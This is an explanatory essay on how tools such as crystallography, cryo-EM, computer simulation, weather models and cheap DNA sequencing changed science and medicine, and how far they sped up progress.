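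Research on epidemics shows the same growth. Michalska and Joachimiak (2021), in *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank*, count about 20 structures from the international effort on the first SARS virus between 2003 and 2007, and over 1,200 for the virus that causes COVID-19 by early 2021. Better tools explain only part of the difference, because far more laboratories worked on COVID-19.

### An attempt at mass production

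By 2000, sequencing had given biologists the amino-acid sequences of huge numbers of proteins that nobody had studied. The US National Institutes of Health responded with the Protein Structure Initiative, which was meant to do for protein structures what the Human Genome Project was doing for genes. Proteins fall into families with similar sequences and shapes, so the plan was to determine the structure of at least one protein in each large family by experiment and use computers to model the others.

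The initiative built production lines in which robots purified and crystallised proteins, and the cost of each structure fell. Chandonia and Brenner (2006), in *The Impact of Structural Genomics*, cite an official estimate of $250,000 to $300,000 for a structure from an ordinary grant-funded laboratory. The initiative's centres averaged $138,000 in the year to January 2005, and the centre with the lowest costs averaged $67,000. By 2008 the initiative's supporters put the typical cost at $66,000.

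These numbers somewhat overstate the production lines' advantage. The centres solved smaller proteins on average, and after adjusting for this, Chandonia and Brenner put the centres' cost per amino acid at 66 to 85 percent of the traditional cost. They also warn that nobody had published the method behind the official estimate. Including technology development, the initiative's total budget came to more than $750 million by 2010 for about 4,800 structures, or over $150,000 each.

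Since 2000, 20 percent of the structures from the initiative's production lines were the first from a protein family, against only 5 percent of those from ordinary laboratories. Ordinary laboratories mostly study proteins whose structures are already known, to see how a drug or a mutation affects them. But other researchers cited the ordinary laboratories' papers significantly more often.

The debate over the initiative was largely about whether novelty was worth paying for. A review panel reported in December 2007 that the technology was "highly successful" but that the large centres were "not cost-effective in terms of benefit to biomedical research". Sequencing was turning up new protein families faster than the centres could solve them. Computer models of proteins related to the solved ones were usually too coarse to show how a protein worked, and most biologists weren't using the data.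 Defenders replied that most of the new families were tiny, that the structures made possible more than 40,000 models that nobody could otherwise have built, and that basic research takes time to produce benefits.

In 2010 the initiative turned to proteins that biologists had asked for. Three years later the institutes announced that they would wind down the initiative, which had produced over 9,400 structures. Scientific American's *Two 'Big Science' NIH Programs Get the Ax* quotes Gregory Petsko, a crystallographer and long-standing critic, who wanted someone to "put a stake through its heart". Steven Almo, who led one of the centres, thought it was closing just as the new phase became productive.

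The defenders' point about time looks better now than it did then. Crystallographers can often get the phases for a new protein by starting from the known structure of a related one, and Helliwell and colleagues credit projects of this kind with making that possible for most proteins. The initiative's structures also went into the archive on which Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its AI model for predicting protein structures. But the initiative supplied less than a tenth of that archive, though a larger share of its variety. A smaller programme aimed at useful proteins might also have served medicine better in the meantime. The panel was probably right about the benefits it could see in 2007, but it had no good way to value the later ones.

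### What did structures do for medicine?

The best-known success is the treatment of HIV. The virus makes several of its proteins as one long chain, which an enzyme called HIV protease must cut up before new virus particles can infect cells. Researchers published the enzyme's structure in 1989. It has two identical halves, and the cutting happens in a tunnel between them. A drug that fits the tunnel stops the cutting. US regulators approved the first such drug, saquinavir, in December 1995 and two more in March 1996. Doctors combined them with older drugs, and the US death rate from HIV fell by almost half in 1997.

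Science's 2008 report oversimplifies when it credits the structure of HIV protease with leading to the first protease inhibitors. Chemists already knew from the enzyme's sequence that it belonged to a familiar group, and companies had spent years trying to block a related enzyme to treat high blood pressure. Saquinavir's designers worked mainly from the piece of protein chain that the enzyme cuts. The structure helped more with later drugs such as nelfinavir, whose designers used it to shape the molecule. Getting from structure to drug took only six years, for reasons that also had little to do with crystallography. Researchers already had strong evidence that blocking the enzyme would stop the virus, blood tests showed within weeks whether a drug was working, and regulators hurried because patients were dying.

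In 2019 John Westbrook and Stephen Burley, who both worked for the Protein Data Bank, tried to measure how much structures matter to medicine in general. They looked at 210 new drugs that US regulators had approved between 2010 and 2016. For 88 percent of them, the archive held a structure of the drug itself or of its target (the molecule, usually a protein, that the drug acts on).

A structure can be in the archive without having contributed to a drug, so the 88 percent figure does not measure the share of drugs that crystallography made possible. Aspirin had been on sale for more than ninety years before anyone solved the structure of its target. Timing is less of a problem for the recent drugs, since more than half of the relevant structures had been public for over ten years before approval. Even so, crystallographers and drug companies both choose proteins that seem important in disease,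 so they would often work on the same ones even if neither helped the other. Judging whether structures help would also require the figure for failed drugs. If 88 percent of those also had targets with known structures, having a structure would not help predict whether a drug succeeds.

Looking at how chemists designed each drug gives better evidence. *Impact of structural biology and the protein data bank* (2024), another study by people from the archive, did this for 34 cancer drugs approved between 2019 and 2023, all of which had targets with known structures. It confirmed that chemists had used structures to design about half of the drugs, and found this probable for roughly another third. Cancer is a favourable case, because many of its drugs block enzymes that crystallise well. A review of the whole field, *Benefits of structural genomics for drug discovery research* (2009), found that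 only a fraction of new drugs came from a structure-based approach.

Companies keep many of their structures secret, so public records may understate how much structures have contributed to drug discovery. Burley (2021), in *Impact of structural biologists and the Protein Data Bank*, calls the published work "just the tip of the iceberg", though he is a former industry crystallographer who now directs the archive's American branch. It seems safe to say that structures have become a normal part of designing small-molecule drugs, but it is much less clear how many more drugs patients have as a result. A structure helps chemists make a molecule that binds tightly to its target, but it can't show whether hitting that target will make a patient better.

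### Structures without crystals

Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) removed the need to grow crystals, the step that had held up crystallographers for longest. Researchers freeze a thin film of protein solution by Dubochet's method. An electron microscope then photographs many thousands of separate molecules lying at different angles. Each image is extremely noisy because the beam must be weak enough not to destroy the molecule. A computer sorts the images by the angle of view, averages those that match and combines the averages into a three-dimensional structure. Cryo-EM also avoids the phase problem, because magnetic lenses can focus electrons into an image, which keeps the phase information that a pattern of spots loses.

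For years, images from cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) were too blurred to show atoms in most proteins. From about 2012, better software and new detectors that registered electrons directly made them sharp enough. The Protein Data Bank released 67 cryo-EM structures in 2012 and 7,240 in 2025, according to yearly counts from its American branch, RCSB PDB. Releases from X-ray crystallography have stayed at around 10,000 a year since 2016. RCSB PDB's *Data Deposition/Biocuration Services and Archive Management* (2026) reports that cryo-EM provided 54.5 percent of newly deposited structures in the first quarter of 2026 and X-ray crystallography 44.5 percent. Researchers still have to make and purify the protein for cryo-EM, and small proteins remain difficult because their images are too faint to line up.

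## What did computer simulation add, and what did faster computers buy?

Crystallographers used computers to turn measurements into structures. From the 1940s, physicists also used them for simulation, in which a researcher writes down a system's starting state and the rules it follows, and the computer works out what happens next. Scientists often call this a third way of working, alongside theory and experiment. Everything in the result follows from the researcher's assumptions, as in theory, but the researcher can also change the conditions and may be surprised by what happens, as in an experiment. A simulation runs just as smoothly with the wrong rules, so someone still has to compare the results with measurements.

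### Two early simulations at Los Alamos

Physicists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory, needed to know how quickly neutrons would multiply inside a bomb. They understood that a single neutron flies some distance and hits an atomic nucleus, which may deflect it, absorb it, or split and release more neutrons. But the equations for huge numbers of neutrons in a real device were too hard to solve.

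In 1946 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam was playing solitaire while recovering from an illness, and tried to calculate his chance of winning. The calculation was too difficult, but he could estimate the answer by playing a hundred games and counting the wins. Ulam and John von Neumann realised that a computer could estimate the behaviour of neutrons in the same way, and in 1948 the Los Alamos group ran the first such calculations on ENIAC, an early electronic computer. They called this the Monte Carlo method, after the casino.

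For each neutron, the computer draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and calculates how far the neutron travels before its next collision:

x = −L ln u

Here L is the average distance between collisions. Further random numbers decide what happens in the collision. After the computer has followed thousands of neutrons, the physicists count how many escaped and how many split a nucleus. If the true chance of escaping is p, and the computer follows N neutrons, the typical error in the estimate is

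√(p(1 − p) / N)

With p = 0.3, a hundred neutrons give a typical error of 0.046 and ten thousand give 0.0046. One more decimal place of accuracy therefore takes a hundred times as much computing. Even so, the method works for almost any process that involves chance, and researchers in chemistry, statistics and particle physics took it up.

The second simulation produced a surprise. In 1953 Enrico Fermi, John Pasta and Ulam were looking for a physics problem worth trying on the laboratory's new computer, MANIAC. They chose a row of up to 64 weights joined by springs, and Mary Tsingou programmed it. If each spring pulls exactly in proportion to how far it is stretched, the row can vibrate in a set of independent patterns, and energy in one pattern stays there for ever. The group made the springs slightly imperfect. In suitable units, the acceleration of weight number i was

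aᵢ = (xᵢ₊₁ − 2xᵢ + xᵢ₋₁) + α[(xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ)² − (xᵢ − xᵢ₋₁)²]

where x is how far a weight has moved from its resting place and α sets the size of the imperfection. The computer worked out every acceleration, moved every weight forward by a tiny step in time, and repeated this thousands of times.

The group put all the energy into the simplest pattern and expected it to spread until every pattern had an equal share, much as heat spreads through a metal bar. Some of it moved into a few other patterns, but then almost all of it came back to the first. Nobody had predicted this, and nobody could have found it by hand. It took ten years to explain. In 1965 Norman Zabusky and Martin Kruskal, using simulations of their own, found that such vibrations break up into separate pulses that pass through one another and keep their shape. They named these pulses solitons, and the study of solitons became a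 field of its own, with uses in optical fibres. (In much longer runs the energy does eventually spread out, so the original expectation was wrong mainly about the time it would take.)

### How a computer forecasts the weather

Around 1900, Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed using the laws of physics to calculate tomorrow's weather from today's. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson tried this by hand and published the result in 1922. He calculated that the air pressure at a place in Germany would rise by 145 hectopascals in six hours, far more than ever happens. The actual pressure had barely changed. The error came mainly from his starting data, in which small errors in the winds produced large false changes in pressure.

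In 1950 a group that included von Neumann and the meteorologist Jule Charney tried again on ENIAC. They used a much simpler equation, describing only the large-scale flow of air about five kilometres up, on a grid of 270 points roughly 700 kilometres apart. A 24-hour forecast took about 24 hours to compute. In 2008 the meteorologist Peter Lynch repeated the calculation on a mobile phone in less than a second. The ENIAC forecasts were for days that had already passed (Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet, 2015, *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*). Forecasters in Stockholm made the first real-time ones in 1954, but forecasters could not use the full equations until the supercomputers of the 1970s.

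A modern model divides the atmosphere into boxes and stores the temperature, wind, pressure and humidity in each. It then uses the equations to calculate what these will be a few minutes later. The simplest case is wind carrying cold air from one box into the next:

new T = T − (uΔt / Δx)(T − T_west)

Here T is the temperature in a box, T_west is the temperature in the box to the west, u is the speed of a west wind, Δt is the time step and Δx is the distance between the boxes. Suppose the boxes are 20 kilometres apart, the wind blows at 10 metres per second and the time step is ten minutes. Then uΔt/Δx is 0.3. If the box is at 10°C and its western neighbour is at 8°C, the new temperature is 10 − 0.3 × 2 = 9.4°C. The computer does this for every quantity in every box, then starts again from the new values.

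In 2015 the best model at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) had two million columns of boxes, spaced 16 kilometres apart, and took 1,440 ten-minute steps to forecast ten days. Halving the distance between columns requires eight times the computation, because there are four times as many columns and twice as many steps. The steps must be half as long because this simple method breaks down if air can cross more than one box in a single step. Clouds and gusts are still smaller than the boxes, so scientists write approximate rules for their average effect.

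### A day per decade

Forecasters usually judge a model by how well it predicts departures from the normal pattern of air pressure. Bauer and colleagues report that, by this measure, forecasts had improved by about a day per decade for more than thirty years, so that a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast ten years earlier. ThatsMaths' *Weather Forecasts get Better and Better* (2020) reports that one-week forecasts were by then about as good as three-day forecasts in 1980.

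Computing power in forecasting rose about tenfold every five years over this period, so each extra day came with roughly a hundred times more computing. Part of the explanation is chaos. In 1961 Edward Lorenz restarted a simple weather simulation from a printout that gave three decimal places instead of six, and the new run soon bore no resemblance to the old one. If a small error in the starting state doubles every D days, a forecast remains useful for about

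D × log₂(E_max / E₀)

days, where E₀ is the starting error and E_max is the largest error that users can tolerate. With D at two days, halving the starting error gains two days, and gaining two more means halving it again. The real atmosphere is less generous, because errors in small features grow faster. Bauer and colleagues put the limit for reliable forecasts of dangerous weather at about one to two weeks. To show how uncertain a forecast is, centres now run the model dozens of times from slightly different starting states.

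Computing was only one of the things that improved. Forecasters also got better at estimating the starting state, through a procedure called data assimilation. The computer takes a recent short forecast and corrects it with new observations, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. For a single temperature, the best estimate is

forecast + K × (observation − forecast), with K = F² / (F² + O²)

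where F and O are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. If the forecast is 10°C with a typical error of 2°C, and a thermometer reads 12°C with a typical error of 1°C, then K is 0.8 and the best estimate is 11.6°C. A more advanced version, which ECMWF introduced in 1997 after more than ten years of development by researchers, adjusts the whole starting state so that the model's path over several hours passes as close as possible to all the observations in that time.

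This mattered most for satellites, which cover the oceans, where there are few weather stations. Satellites detect radiation rather than temperature or humidity, as ECMWF's *From space to forecast* (2026) explains, so scientists must work out what state of the atmosphere would have produced it. Forecasts for the Southern Hemisphere, which is mostly ocean, caught up with those for the Northern Hemisphere only after 1999, and Bauer and colleagues credit the new kind of data assimilation. The modern era of satellite observation had begun around 1979, so satellites had been collecting data for about twenty years before forecasters could make full use of it, much as good microscopes were on sale for decades before Koch's stains.

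Older observations also contained more information than anyone could use at the time. When researchers ran much later models on Northern Hemisphere observations from 1950 to 1970, the forecasts stayed useful about two days further ahead than the original ones.

The credit is hard to divide because the improvements reinforce each other. Better physics makes the short forecast more accurate, which makes it easier to use more observations, which improves the next forecast. *Factors influencing skill improvements in the ECMWF forecasting system* (Källén and Magnusson, 2013) concludes that improvements to the model's grid and physics contributed most over the previous thirty years. Better starting states made a large contribution around 2000, and additional observations contributed less. But the study begins after satellites arrived and leaves out the tropics, so it probably understates how much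 observations have contributed since 1950.

Unlike most scientists, weather forecasters find out every day whether they were right. They can test a change to the model on thousands of past cases and then check how it performs in daily use. The forecast is also the finished product. When ECMWF's model predicted the unusual path of Hurricane Sandy eight days ahead in 2012, people could act on the forecast without a further decade of development. A gain of one day of forecast range per decade may therefore be close to the best that steady improvement of an instrument can deliver to the public.

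### How much did computing power buy?

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure this in five areas. They collected records of how well computers had performed and how much computing power they had used, then fitted a straight line of the form

performance = a + b log₁₀(computing power)

so that b is the gain from ten times the computing. They also calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for.

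| Area | Gain from ten times the computing | Variation that computing accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 rating points | 88% |
| Go | 246 rating points | 49% |
| Temperature forecasts, three days ahead | error smaller by 0.33°F | 94% |
| Protein structure prediction | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| BP's offshore exploration | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The Go and protein results are now out of date, since AI systems have long since beaten the best Go players and transformed protein structure prediction. The protein result is also based on only five data points.

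The weather data come from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). Its average error in forecasting temperatures three days ahead fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, while its computing power grew by about half every year. If this trend continued, reducing the error by another degree would take about a thousand times more computing power. Thompson and colleagues found the same pattern in all five areas, with steady gains requiring exponential growth in computing power. That growth was affordable only because the price of computing kept falling.

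In engineering, simulation replaces expensive trials. Aircraft designers use it to decide which wings to test in a wind tunnel, and oil companies use it to decide where to drill. An oil company sends sound waves into the ground and records the echoes. It then simulates how the waves would travel through different arrangements of rock, and looks for one that would produce the same echoes. In the late 1970s computers could not handle the full equations for complex rock, so companies pieced together two-dimensional slices. Three-dimensional models became possible by 1982. Thompson and colleagues cite success rates of 70 percent for wells drilled using these models and 30 to 35 percent for wells drilled without them. An onshore well costs $5 million to $8 million, so avoiding a dry one saves enough to pay for a lot of computing.

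At BP, a tenfold increase in computing was associated with a drilling success rate 43 percentage points higher. But success at any given level of computing fell by 14 points a year, because companies had already drilled the easier places. BP's computing grew by about 70 percent a year, which by these figures added about ten points a year and left a net loss of about four. Taken literally, this means a fall of some eighty points over two decades, which is hard to believe. The figures are better evidence that computing helped as drilling got harder than of how much it helped. They also cover only BP, because the data for the three other companies that Thompson and colleagues had hoped to include were too sparse or unreliable.

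### What two rising lines can show

The shares in the last column of the table measure correlation, not how much of the improvement computing caused. Computing power and forecast accuracy both rose for decades, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. NOAA's computing power grew so steadily that the calendar year alone accounts for 98 percent of the variation in its logarithm. A line based on the year, or on anything else that improved steadily, would fit the forecasts almost as well. The correlation is what one would expect if computing drove the improvement, but it can't separate the effect of computing from the effects of satellites, data assimilation and physics.

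Such a reading would be far off for chess, where computing accounts for 88 percent of the variation but better programs must have contributed much more than the remaining 12 percent. Thompson and colleagues mention a test suggesting that a modern chess program on an ordinary 1994 computer would have played at the level of Garry Kasparov, the world champion. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, needed a supercomputer with 480 specialised chips.

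Thompson and colleagues reply that their case for cause and effect doesn't rest on the correlation. Before NOAA buys a faster computer, its staff let a new method run for longer than a real forecast would allow and check whether the result improves. Such tests show that more computing makes forecasts better, but not how much of the past improvement came from it.

They also ran a stricter statistical check of whether performance jumped when computing did. For weather, the link held only for three-day forecasts, where the gain from ten times the computing shrank from 0.33°F to 0.21°F, and it disappeared for forecasts of four to seven days. For BP, the gain halved to 22 points. This check can miss real effects, since programmers may need years to take advantage of a new machine. Much of the progress probably needed more computing, but computing alone would probably have produced much less of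 it.

### AI models and the cost of a forecast

Since 2025, major weather centres have used forecasting models that don't solve the equations of physics. ECMWF's AI model is a neural network trained on past weather to predict how the atmosphere will change over the next six hours. It takes in the current state and the state six hours earlier, and uses each prediction as input for the next step. A ten-day forecast takes 40 steps, compared with well over a thousand for a physics-based model.

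ECMWF began running a single AI forecast alongside its physics-based one in February 2025 and added a set of 51 AI forecasts in July. ECMWF (2025) reports that the set uses about a thousand times less energy than the physics-based system, runs more than ten times faster, and is up to 20 percent better on many measures. NOAA followed in December 2025 with a model that needs up to 99.7 percent less computing than its traditional counterpart, according to ForecastWatch's *NOAA Launches New Suite of Weather Models* (2026).

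Part of ECMWF's saving probably comes from a coarser grid. The AI model's grid points are 31 kilometres apart, against 9 for the physics-based set, and by the eightfold rule a physics-based model would need about forty times less computing at 31 kilometres than at 9. *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models* (Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues, 2026) included the energy used in training and estimated that AI models use between 21 and 1,273 times less energy than a physics-based model over a year. Even a 21-fold saving is large, and it is changing who can make forecasts. *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Remete, 2026) describes a package ECMWF was testing in November 2026 that lets public institutions run AI forecasts on machines much like desktop computers.

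These models depend heavily on the older instruments. ECMWF trained the set of 51 on 38 years of ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, and eight years of its own daily estimates of the state of the atmosphere, according to ECMWF's newsletter. Observations have gaps, so ECMWF built ERA5 by running a physics-based model from about 2016 over decades of old measurements and using data assimilation to keep it close to them. The AI model's training data are therefore partly measured and partly simulated. The AI model also needs the physics-based system every day, because data assimilation still supplies its starting state. Data assimilation already took a sizeable part of the computing for a forecast in 2015, and the AI model does not reduce the amount it needs.

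ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (2026) describes a prototype forecasting system that learns from observations alone, with no reconstructed record of past weather and no physics-based starting state. It can produce a forecast within minutes of the latest measurements, but still needs satellites, weather balloons, ships and aircraft for those measurements.

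## How far did the cost of DNA sequencing fall, and what followed?

Between 2001 and 2022 the cost of reading a human genome, the complete set of a person's DNA, fell about 170,000-fold. Computing power that doubled every two years would have grown about 1,300-fold over the same period. Some parts of medicine benefited from cheap sequencing almost at once, but the output of new drugs did not grow nearly as fast as sequencing costs fell.

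### Sanger sequencing

DNA is a chain built from four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, and the human genome has about three billion of them. In 1977 Frederick Sanger's group in Cambridge published the method that laboratories relied on for the next thirty years. It uses an enzyme that copies DNA one letter at a time. The researcher supplies many copies of one fragment, plenty of ordinary letters, and a few altered letters that stop a chain from growing. The enzyme picks up altered letters at random, so the new chains stop at every possible length. If the sequence begins GATC, the researcher gets chains reading G, GA, GAT and GATC. The researcher then sorts the chains by length and reads the last letter of each to get the sequence.

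At first researchers labelled the chains with radioactivity and read the results off film by eye. In the 1980s Leroy Hood's laboratory in California gave each of the four stopping letters a different coloured dye, so that a laser and detector could read them. Hospitals began to use such machines routinely in the early 1990s, according to *Whole genome sequencing in clinical practice* (Bagger, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2024). By the end of that decade one machine could sort the contents of 96 fine glass tubes at once, each giving a "read" of 500 to 600 letters.

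That is about 53,000 letters per run, which is very little compared with a genome. The machine must also read each position several times, because the fragments come from random places. If it reads each letter c times on average (the coverage), the share it misses completely is about

e^−c

Reading the genome's three billion letters an average of six times each (c = 6) misses a quarter of a percent of them, or about seven million. It also takes about 340,000 runs, so one machine doing ten runs a day would need more than ninety years. The Human Genome Project, which finished in 2003, avoided this delay by running hundreds of machines in six countries.

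### Reading millions of fragments at once

From 2005 a new generation of machines read fragments side by side on a surface instead of sorting them in tubes. The most successful design came from a British company, Solexa, which the American company Illumina bought in 2007. It works like this:

1. Break the DNA into short fragments and fix them to a glass surface.
2. Copy each fragment where it lies, until it forms a cluster bright enough for a camera to see.
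3. Wash all four letters over the surface. Each carries its own dye and a chemical cap that stops the chain after one letter.
4. Photograph the surface. The colour of each cluster shows which letter it has just added.
5. Remove the dyes and caps, then repeat steps 3 and 4 a hundred times or more.

Each round reads one more letter of every fragment on the surface, whether there are a thousand fragments or a billion. If a run costs C and reads N fragments of L letters each, then

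cost per letter = C / (N × L)

Packing more fragments onto the surface raises N enormously and C only a little. For example, the University of Minnesota's genomics centre charges the university's researchers from $3,204 for a run of at least ten billion fragments, each about 300 letters long. That is about a tenth of a cent per million letters, compared with over $5,000 in 2001.

The early machines of this kind read only 75 to 150 letters from each fragment. The cheaper method relied on the results of the expensive Human Genome Project, because a computer worked out where each piece belonged by comparing it with the sequence the project had already assembled.

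### The price of a genome

The US National Human Genome Research Institute, or NHGRI, tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funded. Wetterstrand and LoTempio, in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, give the whole series, from which these figures come:

| Date | Cost per human genome |
|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95.3 million |
| October 2007 | $7.1 million |
| January 2008 | $3.1 million |
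| October 2008 | $343,000 |
| October 2009 | $70,000 |
| January 2012 | $7,700 |
| October 2015 | $1,245 |
| May 2022 | $562 |

The institute calculated these costs from the price of a million letters:

cost per genome = cost per million letters × 3,000 × coverage

The centres switched to the new machines in January 2008. In the year to October 2008, the price of sequencing a million letters of DNA fell about a hundredfold, from $397 to $3.81. The cost of a genome fell only about twentyfold, because short reads require each letter to be read about 30 times on average, rather than 6. The cost fell much more slowly after 2015, roughly halving in six and a half years, which is slower than the cost of computing normally falls.

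For the first several years, hardly anyone sequenced human genomes at these prices. The centres mostly sequenced other species, such as the chimpanzee and the honeybee, and Wetterstrand and LoTempio explain that human DNA became the majority of their output only in 2009. In mid-2010, *Genomes, Populations and Diseases* counted 20 individual genomes worldwide. By early 2026, a single company, Gene by Gene, was handling over 100,000 a month, according to the trade magazine CLP.

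The National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that the first human genome sequence cost between $500 million and $1 billion, and that a second one in 2003 would have cost about $50 million. Popular accounts often give $3 billion as the starting cost, but that was the planned American budget for the entire Human Genome Project. The project cost the United States about $2.7 billion, which also paid for mapping, new technology, the genomes of other species and research on ethics.

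The newest prices come from companies that sell the machines. Illumina (2025) quoted around $200 per genome in August 2025, and Element Biosciences (2026) announced a benchtop machine that would lower the price to $100. Ultima Genomics (2025) advertised an $80 genome, and in October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026) advertised one for $60. UMGC, which owns one of Ultima's machines, says the $60 covers only the chemicals used in reading. The institute's $562 also included staff, equipment and overheads, so the two figures don't show a ninefold fall in four years. UMGC's own charges come to roughly $90 to $110 per genome for customers reading at least thirty at once.

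### The rest of the bill

Neither the institute's series nor the companies' prices include working out what the sequence means. Schwarze, Buchanan and colleagues (2019), in *The complete costs of genome sequencing*, costed every step in a British hospital laboratory in 2016 and 2017. To diagnose a rare disease, the laboratory usually read three genomes, those of the patient and both parents. Before overheads, a case cost £5,875:

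| Step | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the samples | £492 | 8% |
| Reading the DNA | £4,659 | 79% |
| Computer analysis and clinical interpretation | £429 | 7% |
| Reporting to the doctor | £248 | 4% |
| Storing the results for five years | £46 | 1% |

In this laboratory, reading the DNA cost far more than everything else combined, the opposite of the field's joke about "the $1000 genome and the $100,000 analysis". But staff looked only at genes already linked to the patient's condition. If they found nothing there, any further search counted as research, and Schwarze and colleagues left it out. The laboratory also saved money on storage by keeping a short list of each person's variants (places where the DNA differs from the reference) instead of the full data.

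Even if reading the DNA had been free, each case would still have cost about £1,460 with overheads, or nearly £490 per genome. Headline prices are therefore a poor guide to what a hospital pays. In *The cost and cost-effectiveness of whole-exome and whole-genome sequencing*, McElwee, Sansom and colleagues (2026) reviewed studies published up to May 2024 and found full costs of about £2,100 to £4,400 per genome. Some of those studies used machines that are now obsolete, but a newer German costing, *Implementing whole genome and transcriptome sequencing for cancer patients in routine healthcare* (Altbürger, Menzel and colleagues, 2026), still put the cost per cancer patient at €3,860 in a laboratory with 2,000 cases a year and €7,611 in one with 300. Each case involved a tumour, a blood sample and a second kind of sequencing, and the largest single expense was still the surface on which the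 machine reads the fragments.

Spending also understates how hard interpretation is, because a laboratory spends little on a mutation that nobody understands and can only report it as unknown. Hayes and Kim (2015) wrote in *The next steps in next-gen sequencing of cancer genomes* that producing the data was rarely the bottleneck in using cancer genomes. Joyce Ohm, who heads a cancer genetics department in New York State, said in Targeted Oncology's *Speed Is the Story* (2026) that her colleagues can find the mutations in a patient's tumour quickly but don't always know what they mean.

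### What became faster

Prenatal testing benefited quickly because it needs little interpretation. A pregnant woman's blood contains DNA fragments from the placenta, which usually has the same chromosomes as the fetus. In Down syndrome, there are three copies of chromosome 21 instead of two. If a tenth of the fragments come from the placenta and chromosome 21 normally supplies 1.3 percent of all fragments, a third copy raises that share to 1.365 percent. Among a thousand fragments, the expected count rises from 13 to 13.65, a difference impossible to distinguish from chance. Among ten million, it rises from 130,000 to 136,500, while chance typically shifts the count by only about 360.

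Companies began selling such tests in 2011. In 2015 Mary Norton and colleagues compared one with standard screening in 15,841 pregnancies. The new test found all 38 cases of Down syndrome, and standard screening found 30. The new test gave false alarms in 0.06 percent of unaffected pregnancies, compared with 5.4 percent for standard screening.

Sequencing also helps track infections, because small differences between two patients' bacteria or viruses can show who infected whom. Researchers had 1,610 virus genomes from the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013–16, and laboratories had shared more than 15 million from COVID-19 by the end of 2023. McElwee and colleagues found detailed costings of £135 and £239 for sequencing one bacterial sample. Studies based on hospitals in Queensland concluded that routine sequencing would probably prevent infections and save money.

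Sequencing has brought large but uneven gains for rare diseases. In 2021, England's 100,000 Genomes Project published results from its first 2,183 families. It found a diagnosis for 25 percent of the patients, many of whom had been through years of tests. The diagnosis immediately affected decisions about care for a quarter of those diagnosed, or about one patient in sixteen. A diagnosis has value for a family even when no treatment exists, and it can spare the patient further tests. Speed matters most for critically ill babies, and *Multi-Omics Profiling for Health* reports that laboratories can now read a patient's genome in as little as five hours.

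Sequencing has also shown that some cancers that look alike under a microscope are different diseases. In 2013 a US consortium studied 373 cancers of the lining of the womb and sorted them into four types. One type rarely returns after surgery, so some women may be able to avoid further treatment. But cancers with mutations in the same gene can respond differently to a drug in different organs. Hayes and Kim describe a drug that works well against melanomas with a mutation in a gene called BRAF but much less well against bowel cancers with mutations in that gene, because the bowel cancer cells compensate through another pathway.

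Some of the largest gains were in research. The 20 genomes known in mid-2010 included one ancient genome, from a man who had lived in Greenland about 4,000 years earlier. By 2023 researchers had genome-wide data from more than 10,000 ancient people, though for most they had read only selected positions. These data let them trace migrations that had left little other evidence.

A genome-wide association study (GWAS) searches the whole genome for variants that are more common in people with a disease or trait. The first successful ones appeared in 2005. The main public catalogue listed about 72,000 links between variants and traits in September 2018 and over 400,000 by mid-2022. Cheap sequencing explains only part of this growth, because most of these studies used chips that test for known variants and cost far less than sequencing a whole genome. Sequencing helped find the variants that the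 chips test for.

### What leaders promised

When President Bill Clinton announced the first draft of the human genome on 26 June 2000, he said it would "revolutionize the diagnosis, prevention, and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". His prediction has largely come true for the diagnosis of rare diseases and partly for the diagnosis of cancer. Most people with common illnesses such as heart disease or depression are still diagnosed and treated without anyone reading their DNA.

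Clinton also said that "in coming years" doctors would increasingly cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "by attacking their genetic roots". Doctors still can't cure Alzheimer's or Parkinson's. The clearest example of a genetic cure is for sickle-cell disease, which he didn't mention. US regulators approved a gene-editing treatment for it in December 2023. He also thought it conceivable that "our children's children" would know cancer only as a constellation. That could still happen, but cancer kills about 600,000 Americans a year. The US death rate from cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991, but the decline began well before the announcement and owes much to people giving up smoking.

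Francis Collins, who led the American side of the project, made more testable predictions with the geneticist Victor McKusick in February 2001. They expected that by 2010, tests would predict a person's risk of up to a dozen common conditions. Companies were selling such tests by then, so the prediction came true in a narrow sense, but for most customers the results barely changed the estimated risk.

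Collins and McKusick expected gene-based "designer drugs" for diabetes, high blood pressure and mental illness by 2020. This mostly didn't happen. The most successful new diabetes drugs of the period, which include semaglutide, grew out of 1980s research on a gut hormone. Collins and McKusick also thought doctors would probably identify the genetic faults in every tumour and choose treatment accordingly. Many patients in rich countries now have some such test, but Hayes and Kim listed the mutations that clearly pointed to a treatment and found the number "surprisingly low".

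The institute's own promise about price came much closer to being met. In 2004 it set out to reduce the cost of a genome to $100,000 in five years and $1,000 in ten. In its data, the cost fell below $100,000 in 2009, on time, and first dipped below $1,000 in November 2019, five years late. Engineers could work directly on reducing the cost, while the medical promises also depended on biology that nobody yet understood.

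### Eroom's law

The best-known evidence that better tools did not speed up medicine comes from the drug industry. In 2012 Jack Scannell and colleagues divided the number of new drugs that US regulators approved each year by the industry's research spending in billions of inflation-adjusted dollars. OECD's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that this ratio fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. A steady fall of that size means halving every

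60 / log₂(100) ≈ 9 years

Scannell and colleagues called this Eroom's law, after Moore's law (the regular doubling of computing power), with "Moore" spelled backwards. New drug approvals stayed at about 20 to 30 a year until around 2010, while research spending per approved drug rose enormously.

The trend then broke, as approvals roughly doubled and the number per billion dollars rose modestly. Approvals have averaged about 50 a year since 2018, with 55 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025. Spending has kept growing, so the number of approvals per billion dollars has probably stopped rising and may have fallen.

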